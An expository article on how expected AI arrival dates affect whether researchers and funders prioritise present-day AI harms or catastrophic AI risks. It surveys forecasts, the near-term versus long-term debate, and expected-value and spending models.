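# How beliefs about AI timelines shape which AI risks researchers prioritise

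## What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean in debates about AI risk?

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from bias in the software that courts and employers use today to the possibility that people lose control of machines far more capable than themselves. People in the field often divide this work into "near-term" research, on systems that companies and governments already run, and "long-term" research, on much more capable systems that nobody has built yet. Writers have used both terms for several different things, so it takes care to check whether the two groups differ about time, as their names imply, and whether a researcher's choice between them follows from when he or she expects advanced AI to arrive.

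The near-term group largely coincides with AI ethics, the research community that mostly studies social justice and present-day harms, meaning harms that deployed AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy loss, misinformation and labour exploitation. The long-term group largely coincides with AI safety, which mostly studies loss of control and catastrophe from advanced AI. The worst case is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Outsiders easily confuse the two names. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, admitted in a November 2022 talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side, retells the story in *On the troubled relation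 between AI ethics and AI safety* and argues that the fields differ mostly in emphasis, since researchers in both want AI to turn out well for society.

Courts in the United States use software to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 Julia Angwin and other investigative journalists reported racial bias in such scores. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, cited the finding in *The New York Times* and argued that fear of superintelligent machines distracts people from problems like this. This is typical of AI ethics work, which studies systems already in use and whom they treat unfairly. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, uses the case to show how much the near-term and long-term factions can differ. He observes that someone who cares above all about the very long run may disregard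 racial bias in sentencing because it might have little effect on humanity's distant future.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what could happen if AI systems took over the research and development that makes AI better, which people still direct. Each generation of AI might then speed up the development of the next, and capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to check them. The mathematician I. J. Good warned of such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The paper's more than twenty co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

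### A timeline is a distribution

Researchers use "timeline" to mean a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. One common choice of level is transformative AI, which changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Surveys define AGI differently, and a change of wording can shift respondents' estimates by decades.

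In symbols, if T is the unknown year of arrival, a timeline gives for every year t the probability F(t) that T comes no later than t. The median is the year in which F(t) first reaches one half. F(t) may level off below 1, because a person can think it possible that AI never gets there. Surveys and news reports often give only the median, and that throws away most of the information. Suppose two invented forecasters, Asha and Ben, hold these views about AGI:

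| | Arrival by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Ben | 20% | 35% | 50% | 62% |

A survey that recorded only medians would list both Asha and Ben under 2045. But Ben is mostly unsure of the date, whereas Asha is fairly confident. He gives AGI ten times the probability she does of arriving by 2030, and a 38% chance of arriving after 2060 or never, compared with her 5%. They would give different answers if asked whether to prepare for AGI within this decade, entirely because of the parts of their distributions that the median leaves out.

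How much the chance of early AGI should matter to a researcher also depends on lead time, the time between doing a piece of work and someone needing its result. A method that takes ten years to mature comes too late if AGI arrives in five.

### From two camps to four dimensions

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists claim that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists favour attention to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. He acknowledged that he was generalising, since some experts accept both claims. He traced the division to early forecasts that failed. Researchers such as Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. When the machines did not, the field entered a lean period known as the "AI winter", and most researchers turned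 to narrow systems for particular tasks. The dispute intensified in the mid-2010s, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the futurists serious attention and rapid technical progress made both present applications and distant projections seem more important.

The motives Baum attributed to presentists and futurists are only partly about dates. Some futurists want to build general intelligence as an intellectual achievement. Others start from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. They think transformative AI deserves attention even if it is unlikely and centuries away. Many presentists distrust speculation about systems they cannot test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, which combines the belief that it is far off with the belief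 that nobody can yet do useful work on it. Baum based these descriptions on reading and his own dealings with the two groups, not on a survey, so they are only hypotheses about motive. He proposed replacing the division with one between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together without having to agree on which period matters more.

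Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, went further and called the divide a mistake. They described "two seemingly separate communities", one focused on immediate or imminent challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on longer-term and less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They argued for contact between the two because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could strongly affect long-term outcomes, and because people working on present problems could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning. Later policy writers were even warier of dividing the field into two camps, and the abstract of *Bridging the gap* refers only to an "alleged" gulf.

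Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasted short-term issues, which are close at hand, with long-term issues, which are both distant and uncertain. This contrast is hard to apply because a danger can be close but poorly understood.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made that kind of slippage their subject. Going through earlier definitions, they found authors who changed criterion between one half of the definition and the other. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, defined near-term issues by when they arise (society faces them today) and long-term issues by the technology behind them (they arise mainly when AI is much more advanced). Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions that people had been folding into one word:

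- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study issues that researchers understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

The four dimensions (capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity) are all matters of degree. Only capabilities and impacts concern time, so only they can make an issue literally near-term or long-term. Certainty and extremity concern the kind of effect a researcher looks for, so Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives for choosing one topic over another. The dimensions are not fully independent, since someone who wants to study the largest effects will usually have to tolerate some speculation.

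The labels "near-term" and "long-term" do not fit well when a system in use today causes lasting harm. Suppose courts rely on biased risk scores for many years, longer sentences cost families their income and housing, and their children start life further behind. The issue is near-term in its capabilities, because the software already exists, but long-term in its impacts, because the damage stretches over generations. Its certainty is mixed, because researchers can measure the bias now but can only conjecture how long its effects will last. Prunkl and Whittlestone fear that the research community will neglect such questions, including how current algorithms might make inequality irreversible and how applications that consume large amounts of personal data are changing privacy norms.

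A longtermist could reply that the long term means centuries at least, not a few generations, and that nobody has described how an unfair sentencing tool would shape the world for that long. The reply has some force, because Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility of lasting injustice as a research question and do not supply a mechanism. Still, anyone who makes this reply has to say how long "long-term" is, which is the clarification Prunkl and Whittlestone were asking for.

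Prunkl and Whittlestone also drew a map of AI research, with capabilities along one axis and impacts along the other. They placed the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. They placed the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, mostly among lasting effects, but across the whole range from current to very advanced systems. They said their own research was mostly on the lasting effects of current and near-future systems, partly because few others studied these. They also said that researchers had neglected a middle period, the five to ten years over which present trends would change particular sectors of the economy.

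Prunkl and Whittlestone give several reasons why a group may work on today's systems. It may put people alive today first, think advanced AI is very far off or too hard to predict, or believe that today's problems matter as much as any that might come. A change in the expected date of AGI would challenge the priorities of a group that thinks AGI is far off, but need not affect those of a group that puts living people first. They still give dates a large role. They argue that preparing for very fast progress becomes much more urgent if such progress is likely over the next few years, and that much of the disagreement about advanced AI seems to depend on whether large advances are possible any time soon. This second claim is an impression from reading the debate, and one of their own examples does not fit it well. In a 2016 exchange, Oren Etzioni used survey dates to argue against worry about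 superintelligence, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the worry did not depend on an early date.

Häggström's simpler objection to the vocabulary is that timelines have shortened. As late as 2020 and 2021, he writes, people tended to count them in decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis, the most ambitious of that period, put the median for transformative AI about thirty years ahead. After generative AI advanced rapidly, many estimates fell to less than ten years. He proposes dropping the term "long-term" because it can confuse readers when applied to an event that many leading experts think may happen within the decade.

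Häggström's objection concerns capabilities, in Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme. Human extinction would be long-term in its impacts whatever year it happened, so "long-term" is still defensible in that sense. But the old labels are now odd, because many of the people others call long-term are those who expect AGI soonest. Häggström also relies on estimates from people in and around the leading AI companies, and he acknowledges that timelines seem to get shorter closer to San Francisco.

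### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Outside those circles, many forecasters still give later dates, and they rarely give them for the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports figures from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and from a separate group of superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates from a few named individuals who combine a quantitative model with their own judgment. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the February 2026 forecast for the AGI question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published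 the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

| Forecast | Event | Probabilities | Date and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | April–May 2026; the three later figures assume arrival before 2100 |
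| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | "Automated Coder": an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 50% by mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder, as above | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026; assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Metaculus, from 80,000 Hours | One system meets four conditions, which cover conversation, general knowledge, programming and robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | February 2026; nearly 2,000 responses |
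| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | December 2024; 1,580 researchers |

The earliest dates are for the narrowest milestone, an Automated Coder that replaces software engineers at an AI company. This is far short of outperforming professionals in every desk job. When the AI Futures Project charts its views on AGI, it uses a stricter milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it expects after the Automated Coder. Since August 2026, its members have forecast what will happen if nothing like government intervention slows development, so someone who agreed with them on every technical point but expected regulation to slow development would give a later date.

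Kokotajlo's arithmetic shows how much such a date depends on its inputs. He starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August the AI Futures Project gave his median estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. If the starting uplift is instead 1.2, the top of the range in a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the growth from 0.2 to 19 takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and the date moves into 2029. METR itself thought that range too low. The project also made estimates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks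 that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. It finds this somewhat encouraging but remains very uncertain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 2050 also needs correcting, because it is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the typical expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two panel medians that may come from different people. The forecasts are also for when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it does arrive by then.

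The main problem with the AI Impacts survey is the wording. When asked when machines could automate every occupation, the researchers gave a 50% date of 2098, 56 years later than their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. The two events are nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey does not know why the answers differ so much. The sample also has gaps. Only 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts drew its list from venues where those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that samples over-represent people who are optimistic about progress.

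Recent progress gives some reason to think the later dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, the median forecast of experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. Underestimating a year's progress on software tasks does not directly imply a similar error about AGI, which may depend on abilities that improve more slowly, but it is hard to see it as support for longer timelines.

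Forecasts were still changing in late 2026. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 timelines update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Taken at face value, that date is earlier than Kokotajlo's April median for the Automated Coder alone.

### Four tests of the timeline explanation

If beliefs about AI timelines explain why some researchers work on present-day harms and others on catastrophe, four things should be true, and each can be checked.

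1. The groups differ on dates. If people in AI ethics and AI safety gave the same timeline for the same event, timelines could not be what separates them. A fair comparison needs one definition of the event and more than the median, since a group of Ashas and a group of Bens would look identical on medians alone.

2. Dates go with priorities among individuals. Two groups can differ on average in dates and in priorities without the one having anything to do with the other. Within a single sample, people who expect AGI earlier should also be the ones who give catastrophe more weight. A correlation would still leave the direction open, because someone who already fears catastrophe may read more about fast progress and come to expect it.

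3. The gap shrinks once people hold dates equal or extend the horizon. Take an ethics researcher and a safety researcher who both expect AGI in 2035, or ask two people who disagree about this decade to judge the risk over several centuries instead. If the date is their crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question, most of their disagreement about the risk should disappear. Whatever remains needs another explanation.

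4. Priorities move when dates move. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys by AI Impacts, researchers' 50% date for machines that do every task better came forward from 2061 to 2042. Researchers and funders whose own dates shortened in those years should have changed what they work on or pay for, and should have done so after the dates changed. The period also brought ChatGPT and a great deal of money into the field, either of which could have redirected people who never revised a forecast, so the best evidence comes from cases where someone gave the new date as the reason for the new priority.

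## How does an expected date change which risk is worth working on?

A researcher with one year to spend could audit the risk scores that a court uses, and spare some defendants unfair sentences almost at once. Or she could develop a method for keeping control of very capable AI, which would help only if such AI arrives and the method still fits it. To compare the two, she has to value work that would become useful at an unknown date, and that value depends partly on when she expects such AI to arrive.

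The expected value of her year on catastrophe is a sum over every date at which AGI might arrive:

V = Σ p(t) × S × c(t) × k(t) × d(t)

- p(t) is the probability, from her timeline, that AGI arrives t years from now.
- S is the stakes, meaning how much better the world would be without the catastrophe.
- c(t) is the chance that her work, if still fully relevant, prevents a catastrophe when AGI arrives.
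- k(t) is the share of the work that is still relevant by then.
- d(t) is the discount she applies because the benefit comes late.

The audit's benefit comes now, so calculating its value requires no such sum. If we set that value to 1, then V = 1 means the two projects are equally good.

### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the project on catastrophe would be worth 20 audits if AGI arrived tomorrow, but loses 10% of its relevance each year because AI systems change and other people solve the same problems. The researcher also discounts later benefits at 3% a year. For simplicity, c does not vary with the date.

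| Arrival | Relevance left | Discount factor | Value (audit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 0.86 | 10.2 |
| 40 years | 1.5% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Moving AGI's expected arrival from 5 years away to 40 cuts the catastrophe project's value by a factor of about 112. Lost relevance accounts for a factor of about 40 and discounting for 2.8. The project is worth ten times as much as the audit if AGI is 5 years away, but one-eleventh as much if AGI is 40 years away.

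The ranking flips only because the project's lead at 5 years was smaller than 112 to one. With a lead of 500 to one, the project would still be ahead by more than four to one at 40 years. If the audit had been ahead at 5 years, it would have been ahead at every later date. So a change of date can reverse priorities only for people whose other estimates fall within a certain range.

The date is uncertain, so suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in 5 years and a 90% chance of arriving in 40. A researcher who planned for the median, 40 years, would choose the audit. But the catastrophe project's expected value is 1.10, slightly higher than the audit's, and about 93% of that value comes from the early case. If the late date moves from 40 years to 60, the project's value falls only to 1.02. If the chance of early arrival halves to 5%, its value falls to 0.60 and the audit becomes the better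 choice. The chance of early arrival therefore matters much more than the median. This is the reasoning behind a threshold like the 10% chance that the funder Open Philanthropy adopted.

The same arithmetic gives different results for Asha and Ben, the two invented forecasters who share a median of 2045. If we place the probability in each band of their table at roughly the band's middle (2, 6, 14 and 26 years from now) and count anything later as worthless, Ben values the catastrophe project about twice as highly as Asha does, even though he thinks it much more likely than she does that AGI comes after 2060 or never.

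The fall in value depends on the yearly rates, and estimates of these vary widely. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of the day would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Over 28 years that is a loss of between 4% and 15% a year, so 10% is plausible for research tied to current systems. For safety research in general they chose 3%, plus a 2% yearly discount for other disasters that might make the work pointless. At those rates, moving the expected date from 5 years away to 40 divides the value by about 6 instead of 112. They thought that influence over AI developers decays much faster, at 25% a year, because companies rise and fall. At that rate the same delay divides the value by nearly 13,000. A person who lobbies AI companies therefore has far more reason to care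 about dates than one who works on theory.

### When moral weights outrun dates

The catastrophe project's value is proportional to the stakes, S. Suppose the researcher switches from counting only people alive today to counting everyone who might ever live. If that makes the stakes a million times larger, the project is worth about 90,000 audits even when AGI is certain to take 40 years. At the rates in the example, AGI would have to take a further 102 years to cancel out that increase. Ordinary disagreements about AGI dates are smaller than that, so for someone with this moral view the timeline hardly affects the choice between working on catastrophe and working on present-day harms. It may still affect which work on catastrophe to do.

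A millionfold change in c would have the same effect. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars implies that c is near zero for anything anyone could do now. With c that low, the audit is the better choice unless the stakes are astronomical.

Even people who care about the far future disagree about whether the stakes are that large. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Toby Ord (2014) presented a simple model in which the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming, and asked what further assumptions would make it vast. Thorstad (2023) argued in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading estimates are much too high, partly because they ignore background risk, the other dangers that humanity would still face after surviving this one. If every later century carries a 10% chance of extinction, preventing a catastrophe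 in this century adds about ten centuries on average, rather than millions of years. A tenfold increase in stakes offsets only 17 years of delay in the example, and people disagree about the date of AGI by that much. On Thorstad's view, then, dates can matter a great deal to a longtermist too.

### Work that comes too early or too late

In the cases discussed so far, AI arriving later only lowers the value of work. But some work needs time, and some does more good the earlier it is done. Ord set out these considerations in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, where "labour" means people's time and effort.

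His main argument for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less anyone knows about its form or how to reduce it. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safer, then find that a different part of AI mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. If they had waited, they could have chosen more useful work. The formula represents this nearsightedness as a low k(t).

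Ord gave four reasons to start early:

- Course setting. If a movement is heading the wrong way, it gains more by turning sooner.
- Self-improvement. A person who gets training early has longer to use it, and so does an organisation that becomes more efficient.
- Growth. An hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work by other people.
- Serial depth. Some research has to go through stages, as a skyscraper needs one storey before the next, and adding people cannot compress them.

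He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most. He was also unsure how its benefits compare with the drawbacks of starting on the wrong problem.

Ord then applied this to AI. In a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers surveyed. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought it plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while recruiting or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He recommended putting more early effort into building the field and leaving most specialist technical work for later decades. He made exceptions for research that would show whether the risk was credible, or that would draw in academics and donors.

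These multipliers are Ord's guesses, but the structure of his argument makes the date important in a way that the court example did not. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years should recruit, while someone who expects it in five does better to work on the problem directly, because recruits would not have time to train others. By 2026 Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, according to *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. That was twelve years away, less than half the time he was planning for in 2014.

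The example can also include lead time. A theoretical project might take ten years to produce anything but then lose only 2% of its relevance a year. It too would be worth 20 audits at full strength. If AGI arrives in 5 years, the project is worth nothing. With a 10% chance of arrival in 5 years and a 90% chance in 40, it is worth about 3 audits, nearly three times as much as the quick project. The quick project is worth more only if the chance of early arrival exceeds about 24%. So a researcher who raises her estimate of early AGI from 10% to 30% should keep working on catastrophic risk but switch to the quick project.

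### Comparing early and late scenarios

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought this picture overlooked the fact that only people already working can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many future researchers will be able to work on AI that arrives late. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) built this point into a calculation comparing safety work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at human-level AI in 20 to 70 years ("later"). He left out dates beyond that because current work would matter less for them.

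The calculation relies on diminishing returns. If a problem's difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is all the relevant work people will do before they need the answer. AI that comes soon leaves less time for work, so x is smaller and each extra unit adds more to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt's ratio of the value of "soon" work to "later" work has three factors: how likely the scenarios are relative to each other, how well today's work fits each, and how many times more work the later problem will receive in total.

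He asked researchers at the institute for estimates and used the medians. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but today's work suited the early scenario 1.5 times as well, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives about 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was worth more than three times as much as extra work on the late one.

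This assumes that work done today does not affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model that assumes nearly the opposite, with effort on each problem growing exponentially and a 1% increase now remaining a 1% increase permanently. In that model, the date when people need the solution no longer matters, but the size of the extra work relative to existing work does. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received 3 times as much past work, so the ratio became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and work on late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and tentatively concluded that the field should give more attention to AI that comes soon.

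He was right to be cautious, because the direct-work model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and about 153 with their highest. The likelihoods have changed since 2015, when he wrote that almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely. Interpolating the 2026 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gives roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within 20 years and a little under one in two for the next 50, a ratio of about 0.7. With the other 2015 medians unchanged, the direct-work model would favour early scenarios by about ten to one. Those medians have probably changed too, since many more people now prepare for early arrival, which lowers the value of joining them.

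Cotton-Barratt also noticed a psychological deterrent to working on unlikely dangers. If a danger has a 1% chance of arriving soon, it almost certainly won't, and afterwards people will tend to feel that the chance was never real. Few want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. He suspected that this fear discouraged people from preparing for early AI more than the appeal of close, concrete problems attracted them to it.

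### How fast a funder should spend

Unlike a researcher with one year to spend, a funder can save money for later. Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Research and influence have diminishing returns and lose value over time. Together they determine how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises the chance of success averaged over the timeline, with the 2% yearly discount.

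They ran the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, AGI arriving that year would have had a 25% chance of going well, in the medium case 10% and in the hard case 4%. These were the best average spending rates up to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
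| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The hard case has ranges because the article gives different figures in different places. Every rate is above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending at the time. At medium difficulty, the best spending schedule beat a constant 4% a year by 39% with a median date of 2030 and by 12% with a median date of 2050.

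Whether a funder who thinks safety is hard should spend or save depends on when they expect AGI. If it is close, they should spend very fast, because there will be no second chance. If it is decades away, they should save until they have enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

The model's roughly 40 inputs are weak. Cook, who supplied the estimates, said he had given some only about five minutes' thought. More than half of the fortune he attributed to the effective altruism community, which paid for most of this work, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the article appeared. In the main model, savings only grow until someone spends them, so it leaves out the risk of losing money while waiting. Cook later added a version in which nearly all the inputs are uncertain and capital can shrink. Its best constant spending rate was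 4–6% a year, well below the rates for a 2030 median but still above actual spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different set-up, in which donors decide once a decade and value whatever capital remains after AGI. In that model too, donors spend faster when timelines are shorter.

A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated the value of correcting a mistaken timeline. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines would do 40% better by learning that short ones were right and changing the schedule to match. Correcting the opposite mistake was worth 20%. These gains are small beside a 112-fold change in the value of a project, partly because a sensible schedule already spreads money over many years. The model also assumes that all the money goes to AI risk, so a funder can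 use it to decide when to spend but not whether to fund work on present-day harms instead.

### Should people act as if timelines are short?

Some people in AI safety go further than Cotton-Barratt and argue for planning as if AGI were coming soon, even while thinking it probably is not. They reason that if AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will probably be greater, and today's systems will be a better guide to what it will look like, whereas if it comes late, there will be time to adjust.

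The example gives this argument some support. With a 10% chance of arrival at 5 years, 93% of the quick project's value came from that early case, so a researcher who ignored the late case would have judged the project almost correctly. But she would have valued the slow theoretical project at zero, when it was worth nearly three times as much as the quick one. Researchers can therefore safely ignore late arrival only when every project they are considering pays off quickly.

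Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good a person's work would do, which it calls leverage, if AI fully took over AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This is separate from how likely each date is. According to the note, short timelines are neglected and riskier, but longer ones allow more growth in money, people and understanding. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027.

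The note also covers the value of preventing an AI takeover, since humanity could avoid one and still end up badly, for instance if a handful of people seized power. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Both rated it higher with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%, mostly because a slower transition leaves less room for a coup. Both rated it lower for 2045 than for 2035, as they think an authoritarian state is more likely to lead in AI by then. Before accounting for how likely each date is, these figures favour focusing on 2027 only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. If she thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, she would need to reduce it roughly four times as much.

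Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well pass the 1.3 to 1.5 test, but that funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. It thinks that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if timelines are 2 to 10 years, with direct work towards the short end of that range and funding towards the long end. For work on improving a future without takeover, it puts the highest leverage at timelines of more than 10 years. Forethought's researchers say they could easily have ranked these differently on another day, and two of them gave estimates of 57% and 16% for the chance that people with good enough values would be in charge after a 2027 transition. The numbers should carry little weight. The more useful result is that whether work counts for more if AGI comes soon depends on the person and the kind of work.

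Ord reaches a similar view in *Broad Timelines* through different reasoning. His 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within 5 years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so he estimates that a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. He advises governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it.

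The 80% figure holds only if a book would be equally valuable in every possible future. Suppose it would matter three times as much in the worlds where AI arrives within five years. Those worlds would then account for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units of value and all the others for 0.8, so a book that came too late for them would lose 43% of its expected value. Ord acknowledges that early neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing late. He still guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should keep to it about half the time, since people's best options are often several times better than their second best. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one with the most impact as a common mistake. The regret an author would feel if a book came out too late is a poor reason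 not to write it when the odds are four to one that it will be in time.

### What people alive today would gain

Much of the case for working on catastrophic risks seemed to depend on very large stakes, which meant counting future people. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, pointed out that many people don't want to make sacrifices for the far future, and looked for other reasons to act. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, worked out how much spending on prevention concern for living people would justify, using the cost-benefit methods that United States agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

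They considered a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They judged that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the programme's cost.

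These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a central value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The weak point is the size of the reduction, which Shulman and Thornley support by asking readers to imagine many versions of the present world and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They give no measurement that would persuade a reader who doubts this.

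Their figures are also weaker evidence about AI than they may seem, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. A person who is sure that AGI will not come within ten years could drop AI from the programme and accept nearly all the rest. For AI alone, if 0.1 percentage points of risk reduction is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about 1 in 65,000. If the benefit came after 40 years instead of 10, the required reduction would rise to about 1 in 8,500 at a 7% discount rate, and somewhat further because many of today's Americans would have died by then and some of the research would be out of date. That requirement is still low, so for a government that takes even a small risk of AI catastrophe seriously, a late date weakens the case for spending at this level without removing it.

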